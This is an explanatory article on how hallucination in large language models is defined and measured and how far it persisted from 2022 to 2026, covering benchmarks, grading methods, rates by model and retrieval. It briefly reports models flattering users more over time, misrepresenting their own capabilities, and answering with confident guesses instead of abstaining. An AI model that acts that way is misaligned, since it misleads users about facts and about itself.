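# The persistence of hallucination in large language models, 2022 to 2026

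## What a hallucination is and how its rate is calculated

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Such models run ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and most other chatbots. They answer many questions correctly, but they also state falsehoods in the same fluent and assured prose. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations, or sometimes confabulations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, define them as plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. In an example from November 2025, they asked three chatbots what the initials PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained by declining to answer or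 saying it did not know.

Developers have worked on the problem since OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in 2022, but have not solved it. OpenAI reported in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that GPT-5, then its newest model, hallucinated much less than its predecessors but still did so.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on automatic summaries then used it for any claim that the source document does not support, even a true one. It later came to cover factual errors in general. The same answer can therefore be a hallucination in one sense but not in another. Suppose a user gives a model a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and asks where Holmes lives. If the model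 replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, a summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies general knowledge questions might not, because it is true.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, instead define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text the user supplied. By this definition, a model whose training data end in 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host after the Paris games. The distinction has some merit because outdated knowledge and invention need different remedies. But outsiders can seldom inspect training data (Bang and colleagues had to assume that it included Wikipedia), and the user ends up with a false belief either way. Most tests of factual knowledge therefore compare answers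 with real-world facts. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage of the term. It also cites an objection that the word suggests misperception, whereas a model generates text without regard to whether it is true.

### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. OpenAI explains that this text is not labeled true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. A model that has only been pretrained may complete "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" with a date even if his birthday is not in its training data.

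Post-training turns this text-completer into an assistant. Developers show it example conversations, collect human judgements about which answers are better, and reward the answers they want, which can include "I don't know". Reasoning models go through further post-training with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. They learn to write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

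Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested models' calibration in two ways in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage, and they asked each question 100 times to see how often the most common answer came back. The stated percentages were consistently too high. Good calibration does not by itself make a model truthful. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated but hallucinates every time.

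### What the tests look for

Researchers commonly measure three forms of hallucination: false answers to questions asked without any documents, claims that a supplied document does not support, and invented references or quotations.

A closed-book question is one that the model must answer from memory, without search or documents. The standard closed-book test is SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI. It has 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Human annotators wrote each question to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time. A second annotator answered it independently, and the question stayed in only if the two answers agreed. The annotators also tried each question on four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong. Because this selection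 makes SimpleQA hard by design, an error rate on it does not estimate how often a chatbot errs in ordinary use.

In a grounded task, the model receives a document and must keep to it, so a hallucination is any claim the document doesn't support, even if the claim is true. Annotators for *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of hand-checked summaries, were instructed not to confuse "faithful" with "factual". The software company Vectara ranks models on such a task. It has each model summarise more than 7,700 articles, checks every summary with a detection program, and reports the percentage flagged. The calculation excludes refusals and counts a flagged summary once, however many unsupported claims it contains. Other tests count individual claims, or only the most serious ones. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), which examines systems that answer legal questions from retrieved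 documents, reports both overall rates and strict rates for claims that directly contradict the evidence. GPT-4 often did slightly better than GPT-5 on the overall rates but slightly worse on the strict ones.

Invented references can be hard to recognise, because some are only partly invented and automatic lookup leaves many undecided. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 biomedical passages, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no paper in four bibliographic indexes. Claude Opus 4.6 named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76.6%, but Opus 4.6 gave the right authors for 78.7% of those papers and Sonnet 4.5 for only 28.7%. Across the 26 models, the usual error was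 to give the correct first author followed by invented co-authors. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), automatic lookup left 36–61% of references undecided under nearly all conditions, and a manual check of 35 of these showed that the models had fabricated 16.

### Four measures of the same answers

When every response on a closed-book test is correct, wrong or an abstention, accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and the error rate is the share answered wrongly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers plus abstentions. The net score is correct answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, with abstentions counting as zero.

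Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, on SimpleQA. The first three rows below are their results, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong (error rate) | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Hallucination rate: wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 20.8 ÷ 84.0 = 24.8% | 76.8 ÷ 79.4 = 96.7% |
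| Net score: correct − wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts: wrong ÷ (correct + wrong) | 20.8 ÷ 36.8 = 56.5% | 76.8 ÷ 97.4 = 78.9% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy. Over 4,326 questions, it gave about 200 more correct answers but also about 2,400 more wrong ones. Every other measure favours GPT-5-mini, which is why Kalai and colleagues use the pair to argue that grading by accuracy rewards guessing. GPT-5-mini is not dependable either. It was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, and most of its advantage comes from the questions it declined to answer.

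The measures disagree because they handle abstention differently. Accuracy counts an abstention as a failure, so a guess can only raise it. A model that abstained on every question would have an error rate and a hallucination rate of zero, the best possible result on both. Its net score would also be zero, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

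The denominator of the hallucination rate also shrinks as a model's knowledge grows. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 10 has a hallucination rate of 50%. A model with 10 right, 30 wrong and 60 abstentions has a rate of 33%, although it makes three times as many errors. The rate describes what a model does when it lacks the answer, not how often a user will meet a falsehood. On the 6,000 questions of AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low hallucination rate, 26%, but an accuracy of only 16%. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the best accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%.

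The net score combines knowledge and restraint, but someone has to choose the penalty for a wrong answer. Here, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, which may be too lenient for medicine and too harsh for trivia. Wei and colleagues, who proposed this type of scoring, leave the penalty open. If each right answer adds one point and each error subtracts nine, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero.

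Wrong answers as a share of attempts comes closest to measuring how far to trust an answer that a model has given. It can rank models differently from wrong answers as a share of all responses. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated references in 10.2% of all its responses, the lowest rate of the 26 models. But it declined 52.1% of the prompts, and its rate among responses that supplied a reference was 21.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated references in 13.0% of all its responses and declined fewer than 3% of prompts, so its rate was higher than Opus 4.8's among all responses but lower among those that supplied a reference.

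### Grading by another model

Researchers usually have another language model grade the responses instead of reading thousands themselves. They give it the question, the reference answer and the response. On SimpleQA, the grades are "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". A response that contradicts the reference answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. The error rate is therefore slightly broader than the definition of hallucination, because it includes some wrong answers that the model did not state with confidence.

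Grading by a language model works fairly well for short answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two. Bang and colleagues reported that their grader was about 96% accurate. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders built on two different models agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses, though two graders can agree and both be wrong.

The remaining grading mistakes follow a pattern. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had a grader mark each response ten times. The responses whose marks varied most included right answers with extra information, numbers that were nearly right, and replies somewhere between an answer and a refusal. In one case, the grader followed the original instructions and marked a figure of 8,333 UN Volunteers "incorrect" because the reference answer was 8,282. Wei and colleagues had estimated that about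 3% of the questions were also defective, for instance because reputable sources conflict. Haas and colleagues found many repetitive questions as well, including 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and cut the set to 1,000.

Grading errors of a few per cent cannot account for the 56-point gap in error rates between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They might matter for the 4.6-point gap in accuracy if the grader handled one model's style better than the other's. The results on the cleaned test are somewhat reassuring, because o4-mini again had higher accuracy (23.0% against 17.3%) and far more wrong answers (about 74% against 23%).

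Longer and more specialised answers are harder to grade. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a model's grades with human ones for GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The model rejected answers that the humans accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted answers that they rejected in 0.9%, so it would put GPT-4o's error rate at 37.9%, compared with the humans' 28.0%. Graders may be too lenient in other settings, since Kalai and colleagues note that they sometimes pass long answers that are wrong. Human graders also disagree with each other. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), a model agreed with each of two graduate students on about 77% of 200 factual claims, while the students agreed with each other on only 73%. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that model graders favour their own output and that changing the grader can change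 which system ranks first.

Programs that detect hallucinations in grounded tasks are weaker still. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of them from Vectara, tested existing detectors on four sets of human-labelled summaries. None averaged above 78%, where random guessing would score 50%. On FaithBench, which concentrates on articles where detectors had disagreed, the best scored 68.8%. A grader that first saw human-labelled summaries of the same article scored 84.0%. Such errors distort the measured hallucination rate most when the true rate is low. If 3% of a model's summaries contain an unsupported claim and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, it would raise nearly 50 false alarms among 1,000 summaries and catch at most 30 real cases.

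### Why a bare rate means little

Liu and colleagues ask what it means to report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". The figure means very little without the test and the denominator. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for the error rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions. Bang and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for wrong answers as a share of attempts, and Jackson and colleagues use it for wrong answers as a share of the questions not answered correctly. Under these definitions, the same GPT-5-mini run on SimpleQA has a hallucination rate of 21%, 57% and 25%, respectively.

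A ranking of models can reverse when the test changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate in Vectara's summary ranking, 3.3%, while GPT-5 exceeded 10%. When Haas and colleagues tested thirteen models on their closed-book questions, GPT-5 came second and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came last, answering about 74% of the questions wrong. Keeping to a text is a different skill from recalling facts, and a small model can be good at the first but poor at the second.

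The same model can produce different figures on the same test. OpenAI reported that the mini version of GPT-5's reasoning model, which according to its *GPT-5 System Card* is the one outside developers can use, answered 22% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Those figures give a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 24.8% in the later run by Kalai and colleagues. The wording of the prompt can make a much larger difference. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

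## Measured rates from 2022 to 2026

No single test covers the whole period from 2022 to 2026. Researchers dropped some tests once models did well on them and replaced others with harder versions, so the evidence consists of several short series of results. Comparing rates from different tests is misleading. The useful comparisons are between models on the same questions, or between one model's results on the old and new versions of a test.

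### Popular misconceptions and invented references

The best-known test of 2022 was *TruthfulQA* by Lin, Hilton and Evans. It has 817 questions on which many people hold a false belief, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model they tried, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, which Lin and colleagues attributed to their imitating misconceptions in the training text. A reply of "I have no comment" counted as truthful, so a model could score 100% by never answering. TruthfulQA mainly tests whether a model repeats popular errors, but many of the hallucinations that later worried users were invented names, dates and sources.

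In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on the company's factuality tests. OpenAI had designed the questions to provoke wrong answers. The tests were internal, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison.

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT write short papers on 42 topics and looked up all 636 works it cited. They found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 did not exist. Of the references to real works, 43% from GPT-3.5 and 24% from GPT-4 had substantial errors. Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) found an even smaller share of accurate references in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*. Of 115 references in short medical papers, 47% were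 fabricated, 46% were real but inaccurate, and 7% were real and accurate.

By late 2026, the newest models hardly ever invented references in one retest. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Gubailovsky, 2026), a news report in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes the work, by Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague. They chose 50 widely cited behaviours of language models that researchers had described between late 2022 and late 2025, and gave the original papers' prompts to twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically vanished from the newer models, after about 16 months on average. About 60% of the weaknesses were still visible two years after publication, and three had grown stronger, including the tendency to flatter users.

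In a biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, also from 2026, more than half of the responses gave a title that matched no paper, which at first seems to conflict with the result above. Part of the difference arises because their figure averages over models of very different quality, but even the best model fabricated references in about a tenth of its responses.

The task probably matters more. Walters and Wilder let the model choose what to cite, so it could keep to famous papers. Topaz and colleagues asked for a specific missing reference, however obscure the paper. If the Stanford retest used prompts of the older kind, both results can be right. Developers can also read published prompts, and those prompts may have entered later models' training data. The retest is good evidence that the original demonstrations no longer work on the newest models, but weaker evidence that those models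 will name an obscure paper correctly.

### Summaries of documents

Since November 2023, Vectara has ranked models by the share of their summaries that contain unsupported claims. In the first version, models summarised about 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, 3.0%, followed by Meta's Llama 2 70B at around 5%. Anthropic's Claude 2 was above 8%, and a chat model from Google reached 27%. By 2025 several models were below 2%, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was at 0.7%.

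Some of this decline was real, since 27% is far outside any plausible measurement error. But Vectara had replaced its detection program in the meantime, so the drop in GPT-4's score from 3.0% to 1.8% does not show that GPT-4 improved. Given how many mistakes the detectors make, a rate of 1% or 2% probably depends as much on the detector as on the model.

In late 2025 Vectara moved to the current, much larger set of articles, which are longer and include legal, medical and technical material. Rates rose sharply because the new articles were harder. GPT-5, for example, scored 1.4% on the old articles and more than 10% on the new ones. Joining the two series would therefore show a roughly sevenfold increase in hallucination even though the model had not changed.

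Models have so far improved less on the new set than on the old one. CodingFleet, a software vendor's blog, lists rates of 9.3% for GPT-5.5, 5.5% for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution. If they are right, OpenAI's leading model improved only slightly on this task between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and a small model again did better than larger models in its family.

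### SimpleQA and its successor

The record for short factual questions starts in 2024, when Wei and colleagues introduced SimpleQA. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer correctly (28.9%), but also far fewer wrongly (36.1%), because it abstained on 35.0%. OpenAI later reported 62.5% correct and 37.1% wrong for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* gives 55% correct and 40% wrong for the full-size reasoning version of GPT-5.

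The error rate of OpenAI's models on this test therefore fell by about a third between GPT-4o and GPT-5, mostly because GPT-5 answered more questions correctly. When GPT-4o failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 98% of the time instead of declining to answer. The figure was 99% for GPT-4.5 and 89% for GPT-5.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned set of 1,000 questions, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy alone does not show how much of the other 28% the model answered wrongly and how much it declined to answer.

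Wei and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models had answered incorrectly, which lowered those models' scores. A later model with the same overall knowledge but different gaps would score higher because the questions were not selected for its errors. Some of the gain since GPT-4o may come from this selection effect. The effect can hardly account for most of the increase from 38% to 62.5%, but no one has measured its size.

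### How AA-Omniscience works

The most detailed recent series comes from AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues at the company designed its 6,000 questions to be closer to professional work than SimpleQA's trivia. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains that the team estimates account for 44% of US wages: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

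An agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications. It then revised or discarded unsuitable ones. A question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law had too many possible answers, for example, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about the last-modified date of the documentation for a version of Python, because the answer has little to do with programming. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set difficult. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are American or British. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that having GPT-5 write the questions could favour OpenAI's models, if the wording suits them better.

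On AA-Omniscience, the model has no search tools or documents. It is told to give just the answer or make clear that it does not know, and that admitting this is better than answering wrongly. A model that guesses is therefore not following its instructions, which makes the test a fairer measure of restraint than one whose instructions don't mention abstention.

The grading model in the original version was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Jackson and colleagues chose because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives. It sorts responses into four classes: correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, while "25" is only partially correct because it is not precise enough. Under a stricter rule, "1.5" is incorrect if the right answer is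 version 1.5.0 of a software library. Hedging can keep a response from being marked incorrect. If a model states that it does not know who proposed a thought experiment and then mentions two possible philosophers, the grader marks the response as not attempted.

Partially correct answers count as zero in the net score, but they are included in the denominator of the hallucination rate, as abstentions are. The denominator is therefore 100 minus the accuracy. Artificial Analysis most often publishes accuracy and net score, which are enough to calculate the rate. Accuracy minus net score gives the error rate, and dividing that by 100 minus the accuracy gives the hallucination rate.

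Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, but GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, larger ones usually had higher accuracy but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

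### Accuracy and hallucination rates by developer

Artificial Analysis has kept adding models to its public results page. The table shows how the leading developers' models scored on the original 6,000 questions, with each developer's models in order of release. All figures except the hallucination rate are points or answers per 100 questions. Where only the accuracy and net score were public, the other figures come from the calculation above. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

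| Model | Results as of | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o (Nov 2024 version) | March 2026 | 20 | 30 | −11 | 38% |
| GPT-5 | March 2026 | 41 | 49 | −8 | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | March 2026 | 38 | 32 | 6 | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | March 2026 | 44 | 45 | −1 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 20 | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 65 or fewer | about 21 or fewer | 44 | about 60% or less |
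| **Anthropic** | | | | | |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 5 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | March 2026 | 46 | 32 | 13 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 46 | 33 | 14 | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 43 | about 73% |
| **Google** | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2026 | 39 | 53 | −14 | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 | 56 | 40 | 16 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55 | 22 | 33 | 50% |
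| **Open-weight developers** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek R1 (Jan 2025 version) | March 2026 | 31 | 62 | −31 | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | March 2026 | 33 | 54 | −21 | 82% |
| Kimi K2.5 | March 2026 | 34 | 42 | −8 | 65% |
| GLM-4.7 | March 2026 | 29 | 64 | −35 | 90% |
| GLM-5 | March 2026 | 27 | 25 | 2 | 34% |

Accuracy rose substantially at all three closed developers, but hallucination rates did not consistently rise or fall. GPT-5.5 is the clearest example. In April 2026, Jackson and colleagues ranked it first for accuracy among the models listed, at 57%. Yet it answered 37% of questions wrongly and abstained or gave a partial answer on only about 6%, so when it did not give the correct answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of abstaining.

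Between Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, the hallucination rate rose from 49% to about 73%, while wrong answers fell from 31 to 24 per 100 questions. Both changes follow from the growth in knowledge. Claude 4.1 Opus failed to answer 64 questions in 100 correctly and gave wrong answers to about half of those, whereas Fable 5.1 failed on only 33 but gave wrong answers to nearly three-quarters of them. A user who asked both models the same questions would have received fewer false answers from Fable 5.1, but also much less warning when it didn't know the answer.

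This does not necessarily mean that Anthropic made its models more prone to guessing, because Fable 5.1 and Claude 4.1 Opus failed different sets of questions.

For the same reason, the most informative pairs in the table are those in which accuracy barely changed. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered almost the same number of questions correctly, but wrong answers fell from 40 to 22 per 100. The drop was larger between GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, two open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to the March figures from Jackson and colleagues, wrong answers fell from 64 to 25 per 100, while accuracy fell by about two points. The developers evidently got the models to abstain more without teaching them many more facts.

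Such gains do not always last. GPT-5.1 made far fewer errors than GPT-5, mostly by declining to answer more often, but GPT-5.2 returned to nearly the old hallucination rate. The rate seems to have fallen again with GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues gave it the highest net score, 44, but it was not among the top three for accuracy, where third place was 65%. With accuracy no higher than 65% and a net score of 44, Astra could have given at most roughly 21 wrong answers per 100. Its hallucination rate therefore could not have been much higher than 60%, well below GPT-5.5's 86%.

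The open-weight models in the table were less accurate, with none above 34%, and they differed widely in how often they gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. That variation may have persisted, although the evidence is weak: a Hacker News comment lists hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 28% for GLM-5.2. The same comment gives 48% for Claude Fable 5, which is inconsistent with the September results for that model at its highest setting. An accuracy of 65% and a hallucination rate of 48% would imply a net score of 48, higher than any model's score on the page. The commenter may have used results for another setting, or from before a revision.

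Small differences in the table mean little. GPT-5's accuracy was 39% in the original paper and 41% on the page four months later, although the model had not changed. The Fable figures are also harder to interpret because Artificial Analysis ran those models with a fallback setting, which lets another Claude model take over some requests. The lowest hallucination rate doesn't always indicate a useful model. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate at 1%, presumably because it almost never answered.

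### Why version 1.1 lowered most scores

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, as well as the 600 questions it had published with the first version. It also corrected questions that were ambiguous or had errors, and added new ones. Most models' net scores fell, although the models had not changed.

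For example, suppose a model gets 3,600 of 6,000 questions right, gets 1,200 wrong and abstains on 1,200, and then 1,800 of the questions it answered correctly are removed.

| | 6,000 questions | 4,200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 43% |
| Error rate | 20% | 29% |
| Net score | 40 | 14 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 50% |

The model has given the same answers, but its accuracy is lower, its error rate is higher, and its net score has fallen by 26 points. Only the hallucination rate is unchanged, because it excludes correct answers. Removing easy questions can therefore make models look less knowledgeable, but can't by itself make them look more likely to guess when they don't know the answer. The new and corrected questions in version 1.1 could still shift the hallucination rate in either direction, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

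Version 1.1 also changed the grader, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already moved some of its grading to a newer model in August, and reported that most models' scores on its overall Intelligence Index shifted by less than a point. That index combines many tests, so scores on a single test could have moved more.

Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception to the general fall. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as of 1 November 2026 it had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, compared with 67% and 43 in September. These figures imply a hallucination rate of about 69%, or between 65% and 73% allowing for rounding. The apparent improvement from 73% is too small to interpret, given the new questions and grader.

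In late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score on the new version, 54. Its hallucination rate was 11%, and only Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, had a lower rate, at 4%. Carbon's two figures imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1, a different company's model and the one with the most factual knowledge, gave about nine more correct answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones.

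### OpenAI's own error figures

Public tests use questions picked for difficulty, but developers can also test their models on the kinds of requests customers send. For the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI gave models prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, let them search the web, and had another model check their factual claims. The reasoning version of GPT-5 got 4.5% of its claims wrong, compared with 12.7% for its predecessor, o3. The share of responses with at least one major factual error was 4.8% for GPT-5 and 22.0% for o3.

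These rates are far below those on closed-book tests, partly because the models could search and partly because most questions people ask are easier than those in SimpleQA. Even so, a user who received twenty such responses from GPT-5 could expect about one to contain a major error.

OpenAI has continued to report progress, but mostly as comparisons with the previous model. *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reported that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 on a set of real ChatGPT queries. Multiplying these improvements together would be meaningless unless the prompts, search tools and checking had stayed the same. Newer models have not always done better, since o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than the earlier o1 on PersonQA, OpenAI's test of questions about people.

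OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement for the GPT-6 series, gives a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement lists this result under alignment, next to tests of whether the model stays within its authorised limits. Elsewhere it reports that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, which is close to the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2. The benchmark therefore probably measures false claims the model makes about itself, such as that it can use a tool it does not have. If so, the drop is welcome but has little bearing on how accurately Astra answers factual questions, such as the date of a treaty.

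Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the published figures had changed twice. Astra's was 4.2% at first, 2% later the same day, and 4.2% again by the following evening. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points". That could reasonably explain a change in a score of 60%, but a few percentage points could be most of a 4.2% rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini consulted, complained that the technical documentation did not give the number of test items. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much of the difference between 4.2% and 2% could be due to chance.

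### How much harder tests explain

Test designers prefer difficult questions because an easy test cannot distinguish the best models from one another, but this makes hallucination look more persistent than it is. On Vectara's ranking, the rise from about 1% to about 10% came almost entirely from the new articles. On SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, initial error rates were high partly because the designers filtered the questions for difficulty. Each time models catch up, test designers remove the questions the models have learned to answer, and the measured error rate rises again.

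But harder tests cannot explain changes in results on the same questions. On the original AA-Omniscience set, a difficult test, wrong answers fell from 49 per 100 with GPT-5 to 37 with GPT-5.5, and to 21 or fewer with GPT-6 Astra. The tendency to guess rather than abstain did not fall as consistently. It was as high for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5, and higher for Claude Fable 5.1 than for Claude 4.1 Opus, even though the instructions invited all of them to abstain.

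A rough calculation for GPT-5.5 separates the effect of the test's difficulty from the effect of how the model behaves when it lacks an answer. GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43 questions in 100 correctly, largely because the test is difficult. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose accuracy on the same questions was within two points of GPT-5.5's, gave wrong answers on half of its failures. At that rate, GPT-5.5 would have made about 21 errors per 100 questions instead of 37. So at least 16 of its 37 errors, or more than two in five, reflect how it behaved when it lacked an answer, assuming it could have held back without also losing correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's similar accuracy suggests that any such loss need not be large.

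## What search, source documents and checking have achieved

Developers can reduce hallucination without retraining a model. Retrieval and web search give the model information it lacks, while consistency and citation checks look for mistakes in its output. All of these methods leave some errors, and retrieval can add new ones.

### Retrieval and web search

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses a collection of documents, such as a company's manuals or a library of court decisions. Software splits the documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists, and adds them to the prompt with an instruction to answer from them. In live web search, the model writes search queries, reads some of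 the results, and can search again before it answers.

Search works very well on short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory and 95.1% with web search. GPT-4o scored 38.2% alone, and a search version of it scored 90%. About 3% of the questions are defective, so there is little room left for improvement. But SimpleQA suits search unusually well, because its annotators had to support each answer with a web page, whereas many questions people ask have no page that answers them.

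Retrieval can fail when the collection contains nothing relevant. The software still returns the passages closest to the question, however poor the match, and the model then has to detect that the answer is missing.

Retrieval can also return a document that used to be right. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 questions in medicine, law, software and platform policy whose official answers had changed. For each question a model answered correctly without documents, they then gave it a genuine but outdated document. Even with no instruction to trust the document, 30% of the correct answers from a Llama model became wrong, as did 37% of those from a Qwen model. When the prompt told these two open-weight models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, also abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

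The same tendency is useful when the document is current. Four open-weight models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, but they were poor at detecting when a document was out of date.

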